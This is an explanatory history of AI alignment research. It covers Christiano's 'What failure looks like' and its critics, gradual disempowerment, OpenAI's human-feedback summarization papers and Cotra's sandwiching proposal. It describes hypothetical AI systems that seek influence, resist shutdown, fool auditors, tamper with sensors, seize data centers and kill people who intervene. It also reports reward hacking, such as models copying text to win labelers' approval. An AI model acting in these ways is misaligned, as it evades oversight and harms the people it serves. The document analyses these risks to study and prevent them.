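Part II is about AI systems that seek influence for their own purposes instead of pursuing the proxy. Training searches through many ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. It might keep an influence-seeking system, which would score well because good work earns it more influence. Such systems would stay useful until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Then, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, they would stop cooperating. A Part I police system hides crime because its goal is few reported crimes, while a Part II system might keep reports low only so that people leave it in charge of the police. Christiano acknowledged that there is no clear line between the two.

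In an article for Vox, the journalist Dylan Matthews took the essay's "influence" to mean influence over people, as when a startup founder wins over investors. On that reading, Part II warns about very persuasive programs. Christiano meant power more generally, with control of the military as a central example. He agreed that Vox had made a mistake and said that his choice of word had probably given people the wrong idea. He thought the article's account of Part I was more accurate.

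### The exchange with Carl Shulman

The researcher Carl Shulman had brought up the Vox article in the comments because he thought the essay misled readers in a more basic way, by leaving them thinking that no robot armies would seize control of the world. He expected AI systems with bad proxies or influence-seeking tendencies to end up controlling military force, after which even a united humanity could not fight back.

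Christiano agreed about Part II but did not think robot armies were a short-term concern in Part I. He argued that if the only problem is specifying goals, developers can probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by having them take actions they predict will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. When things have gone wrong, he wrote, "those videos still look fine". To recognize the problem, people would have to understand facts too complicated for them, and checking whether robots were killing anyone wouldn't help. These videos could be accurate and still leave out what matters, whereas the robot hand of 2017 fooled its evaluators with a misleading camera angle.

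Shulman reminded Christiano of "An unaligned benchmark", which had described an AI that tampers with its sensors. Christiano answered that the earlier essay described how an unaligned system would behave, and that he expected people to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they didn't, he thought they would probably prevent the crudest failures, because most plans to corrupt a sensor include steps that a weaker AI could recognize as suspicious. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late.

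Christiano conceded that Part I was "misleading" about timing, because it described the last period in which people could still act, and that period might look brief to an onlooker. A robot takeover would soon follow, perhaps in about a year. He thought the last sentence of Part I was the most misleading, since it imagines people spreading through the stars with their values as just one force among many. Shulman doubted that the in-between state would last at all. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulative news feeds, while people who had lost the power to undo such harms would soon lose almost everything else.

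In the 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human work obsolete. The "slow-rolling catastrophe" of Part I might therefore take only a few years.

### Whether AI would make an old problem worse

The researcher Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make this problem worse, since organizations already pursue what is easy to measure. He thought that if machine learning could handle only measurable goals, this was a limitation of current methods that a more general intelligence should overcome. Christiano agreed that AI didn't have to have this limitation, but replied that "machine learning" mostly refers to techniques that try many things and repeat what works, or do whatever they predict will work. He was describing what was most likely to go wrong, and he thought that getting past this limitation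 would, in a real sense, require solving alignment. Part I is therefore a prediction about particular methods, and it would no longer apply if developers learned to train AI on goals they can't measure.

Another critic on LessWrong argued that people try a new method everywhere, notice where it doesn't work, and stop using it there, rarely doing much harm. The critic's example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to solve a large class of optimization problems, and later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

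Rohin Shah, who summarized alignment research for a newsletter, replied that there was no real precedent. He took Part I to apply only when AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps over 90 percent. Another commenter pointed out that Dantzig's program only gave advice, which he could ignore, while a learning system that acts in the world can do harm before anyone spots its mistake. The program's vinegar recommendation was also obviously absurd, like the boat circling its lagoon. Dantzig's diet is good evidence that people correct failures they can see, but little evidence of what they do when a failure looks like success.

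The critic also asked why measurability should matter more than other weaknesses of machine learning, such as its need for large datasets or its difficulty learning cause and effect. Shah expected deep learning to overcome those weaknesses eventually. He thought AI would probably also learn to do what people mean, but that it was most likely to fail at this.

### Whether capable systems could pursue vague goals

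Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether the AI systems in Part I made sense. To hide the failures of law enforcement, a system would have to suppress surveys and studies while overcoming creative human opposition. This would require reasoning about as general as a person's, and people can follow vague instructions after very few examples. Ngo asked why such an AI couldn't learn to do the same. If the answer was that it would learn the wrong goal and resist correction, then Part I was just the standard worry about misaligned general AI.

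Ngo also doubted that competition would force people to hand over control. He argued that politicians ignore most of what economists recommend for raising GDP and that the largest technology companies have huge cash reserves, so neither group seemed to be optimizing very hard. He noted that the evidence for the exceptional claims he was disputing amounted to "half a blog post" and Clarke's follow-up.

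Christiano answered that the systems in Part I understand the world and what they are doing, and that he had never meant them to be narrow. People, not the systems, work by trial and error, because they don't understand the systems and can only keep the ones that get good results. He also expected organizations with easily measured goals to become more successful than others as AI made those goals easier to pursue, but he was not assuming that competition would grow stronger.

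The discussion then turned to what an AI would learn from its training, which Christiano called the key point and said his essay had glossed over. Ngo distinguished feedback used in training from evaluation after deployment. Developers need training feedback in large quantities, so it has to be cheap. After deployment, they can evaluate a system much more carefully, and whole academic disciplines might spend years studying its effects. A system trained only on cheap feedback would have no practice at gaming careful evaluation, so that evaluation should reveal its faults.

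Christiano expected developers to also select for good results on the careful evaluations, possibly with very little data. In a simplified case he described, people train an AI on evaluations made after one week, use evaluations made after one year to decide whether to deploy it, and really care about evaluations made after 100 years. Even then, he saw a significant chance that a system that did well for a year would eventually fail. He thought the actual situation was much worse, because people can't cleanly define what they want.

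Ngo thought an AI would more naturally learn to do what people say than to do whatever earns a high rating. He reasoned that it sees instructions throughout training but may never see the ratings, and that for most of training it isn't good enough at fooling people to benefit from trying. Christiano thought it was a wide-open empirical question how training generalizes. If people really tried, he would put the chance of a good result at no less than 25 or 50 percent when arguing with pessimists, and no more than 50 or 75 percent when arguing with optimists. Ngo had first taken Part I to be about systems that lack a good understanding of the world, but by then he was much more sympathetic to the argument.

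### Whether AI would improve human reasoning

Shah somewhat expected people to solve the problem in Part I by default. To him, the essay seemed to assume that human reasoning would not improve, but people could use more capable AI to strengthen it. He noted that Christiano himself had been promoting this approach.

When Ngo made a similar point, Christiano agreed that people might benefit enormously, but said he was concerned with their relative influence. Human reasoning is currently almost the only thing that steers the future. If AI made people twice as good at steering it while automated systems became ten times as good, people would have less control over the future even though they understood more than ever.

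Another commenter saw a problem with asking partly aligned AI to help solve alignment. The AI might pursue the wrong goal in that work too, so people would need to be able to check its solutions. But if they could do that, supervising AI would already be relatively easy. Shah's objection therefore depends partly on AI help with difficult judgments staying trustworthy as tasks get harder, which recursive reward modeling also requires.

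### Whether people could change course

Even if the proxies came apart from the goals, people might fix the problem before the damage became permanent. Clarke spent about 70 hours on this question, mostly during a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Because Part I does not describe AI directly causing extinction, Clarke reasoned, it is an existential risk in itself only if it locks in a worse future. Clarke identified five ways this could happen:

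- Short-term incentives. A company or government that refuses to use AI with flawed proxies falls behind its rivals, even if everyone would be better off refusing.
- Regulatory capture. People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions on them.
- Genuine ambiguity. The available statistics look excellent because the systems are optimizing them, while critics have only a vague sense that things could be better.
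- Dependency and deskilling. If AI does the work of doctors and lawyers, most medical and law schools close, and people lose the skills to take the work back.
- Opposition. The systems resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals, because these would lower their scores.

The British colonization of New Zealand involved several of these. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe had good reason to trade land for guns, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. The trade made the Māori better off at first. About 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they turned to manipulation, confiscation and war, and by 1872 they had substantial control over the country's future.

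Shah thought the analogy fit surprisingly well, and considered dependency and opposition the main reasons to expect lock-in. Clarke also discussed climate change and the adoption of farming, but called this kind of reasoning "far from decisive evidence". In all three examples, the change was hard to reverse. Clarke left it to future work to look for cases where people faced the same pressures and recovered.

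It was also unclear how bad the locked-in world would be. In Clarke's worst case, people slowly go extinct, as insects do today. In his best case, life is much better than now because the proxies turned out to capture most of what people value. Shah usually imagined that everyone alive would lead a great life but have little control over the future. He mentioned this to about six people interested in AI safety, but none shared his impression, and they found Part I convincing as a description of a world where daily life was worse than today. The scenario is too vague to test if readers who find it convincing can't agree on whether life in it is good.

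### The 2021 story

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021) supplied much of the missing detail. In the story, AI runs factories, advises investors and designs weapons, and at first people understand roughly what it is doing. Later they can't tell whether one factory design is better than another, so they judge by results, such as whether the products are popular and whether their own savings grow.

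Early in the story, a financial advisor puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, defensive drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the city's communications so that everything looks fine. People fix these problems by penalizing any fraud discovered later, correcting the audits, and checking on the city by satellite. Where someone might tamper with a camera, people install a hundred more. In the 2019 essay, Christiano had only said that such repairs would work for a while, whereas the story shows people repeatedly improving their measurements and still losing control.

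People lose control because the world becomes too complicated for them to check. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and people can't tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons without asking another AI. They train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, but the watchdogs can always come up with something frightening, and people can't tell the real dangers from the bogus ones. Some AI auditors say there is no problem. Others, trained to be more skeptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand.

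Eventually the machines disable or destroy the sensors, seize the data centers, and replace the training data with images of good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. This ending is closer to what Shulman had described, but it could happen without the influence-seekers of Part II, because every machine is still trying to make things look good.

Christiano did not present this story as his main forecast. In it, alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He wrote in the comments that one of its least realistic features was that every machine's goals extend naturally from its training. He also suspected that a real society would be less competent, with AI committing fraud and theft much earlier. He left out the huge amount of alignment work that would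 be going on by then, much of it with AI help, so the story can't be used to answer Shah's objection that AI would help people keep up.

Later in 2021, Christiano described a quieter default scenario to Filan. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever happens and the person can't find out whom to hold responsible. He said people would struggle to take work back from AI because they would have no equally efficient alternative. If there were, say, 100 billion human-level AI systems and 10 billion people, the systems could also stop them from doing so.

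### Gradual disempowerment

Clarke had worried in a footnote that Part I could happen even if people solved intent alignment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) made a full argument along those lines. One of the colleagues, David Krueger, had also co-authored DeepMind's 2018 proposal. They argued that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work and cooperation. About 60 percent of US GDP goes to pay for labor, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits might have little reason to listen to their citizens, as in some states funded by oil revenue.

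Kulveit and colleagues distinguished relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, which is close to Shah's reading of Part I, people may stay rich or get richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. GDP could rise rapidly throughout relative disempowerment, but redistributing the wealth might not restore people's influence, because they would come to rely on a state that would no longer need them.

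Kulveit and colleagues cited Christiano's essay for the claim that AI labor would be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and again in a survey of earlier work that also covers economists, historians and other AI researchers. Their argument depends less on flawed measurement than Christiano's does. They expected AI to pursue harmful incentives more effectively where institutions already reward bad outcomes, much as in Part I, but they thought society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system did exactly what its users asked. Better evaluation of AI, the aim of recursive reward modeling, would help with the failure Christiano described but would not be enough to prevent this one.

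Their suggestions for tracking the problem also rely on proxies. They proposed measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and using the complexity of legislation to estimate whether people can understand it. These numbers could give useful warnings as long as nobody had a strong incentive to improve them. A legislature judged on the simplicity of its laws might pass very short ones that leave all the details to software.

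*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control as a risk and describes it as unintentional and involving many AI systems. In the pathway it traces, widespread use of AI displaces workers until people can't afford their basic needs. This version of the argument no longer involves measurement.

Jedlička (2026) argued in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out how people would react. Their feedback loops only make the danger worse, and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička borrowed an image from a book on military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The expectation of advanced AI could also cause upheaval before the technology arrived, just as a rumor can cause a run on a sound bank.

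The criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discussed resistance and explained why it might fail. Companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, automated police could stop protests before they had any effect, and countries that held back could lose out to those that didn't. But they did not estimate how much resistance it would take to change the outcome. Jedlička's objection is strongest for harms that people can recognize, such as losing their jobs. In Part I, many people push for reform but can't tell what needs to change.

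## 2019–2021: Language models trained on human judgments

In September 2019, six months after "What failure looks like", OpenAI published the first of three papers that applied learning from human comparisons to text. Christiano co-wrote all three, and Leike co-wrote the third. Earlier experiments had used Atari games and simulated robots, but in amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, people and AI systems exchange questions, arguments and reports. Researchers therefore needed models that could use language. Text also made the evaluators' limits easier to see, because two careful readers may disagree about which of two summaries is better.

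The models were weak by today's standards. The 2021 system could process only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can process a whole novel and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### 2019: Labelers who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word in text from the web. The model wrote four continuations of a text, and a paid worker, called a labeler, picked the best one. As in 2017, the researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. They also penalized the language model for drifting too far from what the original GPT-2 would have written, because otherwise it would have produced incoherent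 text.

The easier tasks were to continue a passage of fiction in a happy tone or with vivid description. After training on only 5,000 human choices, the model wrote continuations that labelers preferred to the original model's 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for vividness. The researchers trained another model to write text that would be rated as positive by a program trained to tell positive product reviews from negative ones. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77 percent of the time.

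Labelers made 60,000 choices to train a model to summarize news articles and posts from the social network Reddit. They preferred the trained model's summaries to short ones written by people 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking 71 percent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98 percent in its news summaries directly from the source. Labelers slightly preferred simply reading the first three sentences of the text, choosing them over the model's summary 55 percent of the time for Reddit and 60 percent for news.

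Copying has an advantage, because a sentence taken from an article usually stays true. When the researchers checked a sample of summaries, the copying model was accurate on 26 of 30 Reddit posts and 29 of 30 news articles. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries was accurate on 8 and 19. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying, so the model was partly doing what the researchers had asked for.

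This doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggested that labelers want to work quickly and can do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." The robot hand of 2017 had won approval because the camera hid what the evaluators needed to see. The labelers, by contrast, had the whole text in front of them and could have judged it better with more effort. Training therefore optimized for their quick choices, which were only a proxy for careful judgment.

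Ziegler and colleagues often disagreed with their labelers. When choosing among four summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time and with the labelers 46 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Bad labels were hard to catch because labelers judged new samples while training was running, typically within about half an hour, and the researchers often noticed a drop in label quality only after the run had finished. They also warned that it was "perilous" to have the same workforce train a model and grade it. A model could earn high marks by satisfying the labelers even if they were judging the wrong thing.

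In one run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the labelers' correct judgments made the model worse. It learned to write whatever they would rate lowest. The error also reversed the penalty for drifting from the original model, which kept the text fluent. Because the instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep, and the labelers had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving them one, like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to halt production.

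### 2020: Changes to how labelers worked

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts with larger models. This time they collected comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check them. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which gave them one less reason to hurry.

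New labelers went through paid training, where they learned which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons and why. The researchers kept labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before seeing a post, labelers had to write down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and discuss differences in a chat room or on video calls. The researchers dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

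In a sample of comparisons between two summaries, labelers now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another. The rates were 77 percent and 73 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. But the standard was still the researchers' opinion, which wasn't very stable. When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95 percent.

Labelers disagreed partly about what matters in a summary. In one post, a woman who grew up without her mother worries that she will cry while shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary says that she doubts whether to try on dresses, which she never wrote, but it also covers her trouble with her bridal party. The other is accurate but mentions only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second.

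The new labelers' ratings also tested the 2019 explanation. On news articles, they too preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, rating them 6.23 out of 7 on average, against 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases with especially large gaps and mostly agreed with the labelers. Thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article, probably because news sites had written them as highlights to run beside the story. The 2019 labelers may therefore have had good reasons for some of their choices on news. The case against them is stronger on Reddit, where they had preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary 97 percent of the time. In 2020, summaries copied in a similar way did poorly there, although the researchers had changed the selection of posts as well as the labelers.

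### Training with a penalty for drifting

Training followed the 2017 loop with two additions. Before the first comparisons, the model learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. During reinforcement learning, the researchers penalized the model for drifting from this initial version, much as in 2019. Labelers compared pairs of summaries from the current model, earlier models and the Reddit users.

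Let x be a post and y a summary of it. Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training writes y, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model does. The full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

If the two models are equally likely to write y, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. The researchers set β to 0.05 for their main models, so a summary that has become 1,000 times more likely loses 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35 points. When one summary scores 0.35 points above another, the reward model predicts that labelers will prefer it about 59 percent of the time. A modest gain in predicted quality could therefore offset the penalty for a large change in how the model wrote. The penalty discourages the model from writing every summary in the same way. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained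 on, where its scores are more reliable.

The smaller of the two main models had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Labelers preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 percent of the time. They preferred those of a model about ten times larger, trained only by imitation, 43 percent of the time. For the larger main model, with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was 70 percent. Part of its lead came from length, because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the models learned to write up to the limit. Adjusting for length lowered the larger model's figure to about 65 percent. OpenAI cautioned that the models had probably not reached human level, since Reddit users don't write the best possible summaries.

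In her 2021 proposal, Cotra treated this paper as an early example of the work she wanted to see. OpenAI later applied the same kind of training to a wide range of user requests (Ouyang, Wu et al.).

### Too much optimization

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how strongly they could optimize for the reward model's score. They trained several summarizing models against an earlier version of the reward model, with weaker and stronger penalties, and asked labelers to compare the results with the Reddit users' summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries, but with more, labelers liked them less even as the predicted score kept rising. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

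In one post, a 28-year-old man asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The summary from a heavily optimized model begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continues with a misspelled, profane complaint about harm to his long-term fitness. The summary of another post, about a landlord who hasn't repaired a fridge, is written in almost the same way. Both summaries use the word "stubbornly" and end with a plea for help, but they still convey roughly what the posts are about.

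No labeler would have approved of this text. The labelers' judgment was sound, but the reward model predicted it poorly for summaries unlike any they had compared. The frozen reward models in the Atari experiments had failed in the same way. New comparisons can correct this kind of failure, but not a flaw in the labelers' own judgment, such as a preference for longer summaries.

The researchers also found milder faults in the reward models. When labelers edited a summary to improve it and made it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time. The smaller reward model usually gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. About two thirds of the training posts concerned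 relationships, and many of those do ask for advice, which may explain the higher scores.

Optimizing for ROUGE, a standard automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, gave worse results than optimizing for the reward models. The summaries stopped improving sooner and at a much lower quality. ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. It matched labelers' preferences about 57 percent of the time when both summaries came from a model trained only by imitation, but only about 50 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance, when both came from a model trained on human feedback.

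People also had more trouble comparing the better model's summaries. In the appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers agreed with one another on 71 percent of comparisons when both summaries came from the larger imitation model, but on only 60 percent when both came from the larger feedback-trained model. The second figure is uncertain by about six points, and the better model's summaries may have been more alike. Whatever the reason, each comparison seems to have become less informative as the model improved.

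### 2021: Judging a summary without reading the book

A Reddit post takes a minute to read, but labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried to train a model to summarize books without asking labelers to read a whole book. They used GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Christiano and Leike managed the team.

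The method works on short passages first and then on the summaries of those passages. *Romeo and Juliet* has 25,433 words, and Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the length of the text at each stage:

1. Software cuts the play into 72 sections of about 350 words, and the model summarizes each one. A labeler judging this step reads one section and picks the better of two summaries.
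2. The 72 summaries come to 5,809 words. The software joins them into seven groups, and the model summarizes each group. A labeler now reads about ten section summaries, or roughly 830 words, and again compares two candidates.
3. The seven new summaries come to 692 words. The model turns them into a final summary of 116 words, and a labeler can judge it by reading the 692.

At each step the model also sees as many summaries of earlier parts as fit. A typical book in the study was much longer than the play and produced about 200 sections, but a labeler's task stayed about the same size however long the book was. Reading a whole book and writing a summary took more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks, so the time labelers spent on roughly 100,000 judgments and sample summaries would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 whole books.

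Training followed the same order. The researchers began with the opening sections of books, because nobody can judge a summary of summaries until the summaries it draws on make sense. Labelers first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared the ones it produced. The same model wrote the summaries at every level.

### How much of the recursive proposal it tested

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) described its work as "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques". Earlier tests of amplification had used toy problems and a program in place of a person, while this one used people and the difficult task of summarizing books. It also put the central idea of recursive reward modeling into practice, because labelers relied on a trained model's output to judge work they had no time to check directly.

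Wu and colleagues said their method counts as recursive reward modeling only if the lower summaries are meant to help a person evaluate the higher ones. Software divided the books by a fixed rule, so nobody had to work out which questions to ask, whereas the user in the fantasy novel example must. Labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which above the first level was a set of other summaries, so a final summary could get the highest rating and still be wrong about the book. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers judge the final summary against the book itself, using the lower summaries as help and looking up passages where needed. They chose the simpler design because the models could read so little at once, and because the alternative would have complicated their software and the labelers' work.

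As a result, the labeler and the model had the same information about the book at every step, whereas recursive reward modeling is meant for agents that understand more than their evaluators.

Training on the higher levels also helped little. A model trained only on the opening sections and the first summary above them did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. The largest model got worse with more training on every level. Wu and colleagues didn't know why and couldn't rule out a bug.

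The paper says that its approach was "directly inspired by" the 2018 papers on amplification and recursive reward modeling. It also warns that optimizing convenient proxies can have unintended consequences, and cites OpenAI's post about the boat. None of the three language papers cites "What failure looks like", although Christiano helped write them all. Research papers often leave out informal essays, but this paper cites several blog posts, so the omission is some evidence that its authors saw their work as a continuation of the technical proposals.

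### How good the summaries were, and where errors grew

To test the results, labelers did read whole books. The researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5 percent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 percent. People's summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events, and it often confused characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president.

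Whole-book summaries got much lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes from every level accumulated in them. Some mistakes began with a passage that was misleading on its own. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance. The model saw only a short passage and reported a proposal of marriage. OpenAI's published summary of *Romeo and Juliet* has Romeo buying poison to kill Juliet at her grave, when he means to drink it himself. In the play, he says he must use the poison at her grave, which a reader who saw only those lines could misunderstand.

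Once such an error entered a summary, a labeler at the next level could not catch it. The training also gave the model no reason to prevent it, since a bad final summary didn't lower the reward for the lower-level summaries it was built from. Poor summaries also made the labelers less reliable, and they agreed with one another less often when their source text was incoherent. Leike and colleagues had left open whether errors would stay bounded along a chain of helpers. Here they accumulated over about four levels, though labelers who could consult the book might have stopped some of them.

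Other failures came from dividing the book into parts. A detail in a mystery may seem unimportant until the last chapter, by which time the summaries have dropped it. Two characters may come to love or resent each other through many small moments, none of which belongs in a chapter summary. The final summary could therefore miss what the book was about even if every earlier summary was a fair account of its text.

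### Work that nobody could check by reading

In all three papers, a labeler with enough time could have checked whether the model had done well. The 2019 labelers could have read the posts more carefully, and the 2021 labelers did read 40 books. The researchers could recognize the copying and the false marriage proposal as failures by comparing the summaries with the source.

Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that summarization was an easy case. An inaccurate news summary does little harm, and anyone who reads the article can spot the errors. They expected the mistakes of more capable systems to be subtler and more serious, and they wanted to extend human feedback to tasks that people can't easily evaluate. OpenAI's post gave the example of answering a question when verifying the answer would take a lot of research.

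Even in that example, the difficulty is partly that labelers have too little time. A labeler without medical training may be unable to tell whether a model has recommended the right one of two cancer treatments, however carefully they read its reasons. None of the three papers tested a model that knew more about its task than a careful labeler could find out. Such a test would also need someone who knew the right answer, because otherwise the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had helped the labelers or fooled them.

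## 2021: The proposal to align narrowly superhuman models

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to run such tests in March 2021, six months before OpenAI published its work on summarizing books. She wanted alignment researchers to look for tasks on which a model already knows more than the people training it. She was writing for herself, not for Open Philanthropy, which hadn't decided whether to support this kind of work. She said that the idea wasn't original, that people at OpenAI and DeepMind had similar ideas, and that her own thinking owed a lot to discussions with Christiano and with Holden Karnofsky, a colleague at Open Philanthropy.

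### What a model can do and what it does

GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, including much about symptoms and remedies. Cotra suspected that it could give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But its training had rewarded it only for continuing text plausibly. If a question reads like a forum post, a plausible continuation is the kind of reply people leave on forums, mistakes included. Cotra compared this to "a strange improv game" in which GPT-3 plays a random internet user. She wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 had absorbed from its training text could get its best health advice, and how they could tell whether they had got it.

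She called such a model "narrowly superhuman", meaning that it could potentially outperform some reference group of people at a particular task. GPT-3 would qualify if it could be better than, say, the online workers a company might hire to train it, even if it couldn't be better than doctors.

The evidence for this hidden ability was only suggestive, since it came from prompts that happened to draw out good advice. In the comments, the researcher Abram Demski described two possibilities. GPT-3 might have something like an accurate picture of medicine but distort it to imitate whoever seems to be speaking. Or its medical knowledge might be so mixed up with everything else it had read that only someone who already knew medicine could tell which parts were true. Better training could bring out the ability in the first case, but in the second there would be little to bring out. Cotra advised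 looking for tasks where a model seemed to perform poorly mostly because of misalignment rather than a lack of ability, though she recognized that both terms are vague.

Cotra was interested in what she called fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, for which no simple automatic score captures success. Developers have to train models for these tasks on human examples or judgments, and a model may be capable of better work than its trainers can produce or even recognize. Some superhuman models don't raise this problem. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and a program can determine who won each game, so nobody has to judge its moves.

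### What counted as a project

Cotra suggested choosing a useful fuzzy task and a model that could probably outperform a reference group at it. The project would then have three parts:

1. Reward learning. Find a way for the reference group to train the model to do the task better than they could do it themselves, and ideally better than they could recognize without help. The method shouldn't rely on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject, because then it might not work for other subjects.
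2. Scalability. Show that people wouldn't have to do much more work if the model were 10 or 100 times larger, or if each piece of work took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate.
3. Interpretability and robustness. Study how the trained model behaves and remove faults such as lying.

Cotra knew of no paper that did all of this. OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries came closest, but its model didn't exceed what the labelers could evaluate. When a reader asked whether reward modeling was already a standard approach, she replied that nobody had published work on a model that could outperform both its evaluators' examples and their judgments.

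She also gave rules of thumb for which projects counted. Researchers should start from an existing model with well over a billion parameters and not make it larger, so training GPT-4 would not count. The project should also need human feedback. Self-driving cars mostly fail this test, because distance from other cars and smoothness of acceleration are probably good enough training signals. The finished model should be useful, since a useless one would suggest that the researchers had picked too easy a problem. These criteria were matters of degree, and a project counted less the more obvious its training signal was.

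### Sandwiching

To go a step beyond the work on summaries, Cotra proposed "sandwiching" a model between people who are less capable than it is at a task and people who are more capable. Her examples were writing short computer programs, answering long questions about economics or physics, and translating between English and French. For translation, the experiment would go roughly like this:

1. People fluent in both languages train one copy of the model, using their own translations and their judgments of the model's. This copy shows what the model can do with good supervision.
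2. People who know English but little or no French try to train another copy to translate just as well. They may have a dictionary and any AI help the researchers can devise, but no help from anyone who knows French.
3. Fluent speakers grade translations from both copies.

Suppose the graders accept 90 percent of the first copy's translations but only 60 percent of those from a copy trained by English speakers who picked whichever French sentence looked best to them. If a new method raises the 60 percent to 81 percent, it has closed 21 of the 30 points, or 70 percent of the gap. If the English speakers' copy had already reached 88 percent without help, the experiment would show little, because no method could improve much on that.

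Cotra expected a successful method to combine several kinds of help. Other models might explain technical terms to the evaluators or find and summarize relevant papers. Researchers might split a hard judgment among many people, have the model explain its work in simpler terms, or get better at training evaluators and filtering out their mistakes. Many of these ideas came from recursive reward modeling, amplification and debate. The English speakers could, for instance, ask a second model to translate each French sentence back into English and compare the result with the original. This would catch many errors, but it could miss a mistranslation that both models make in the same way.

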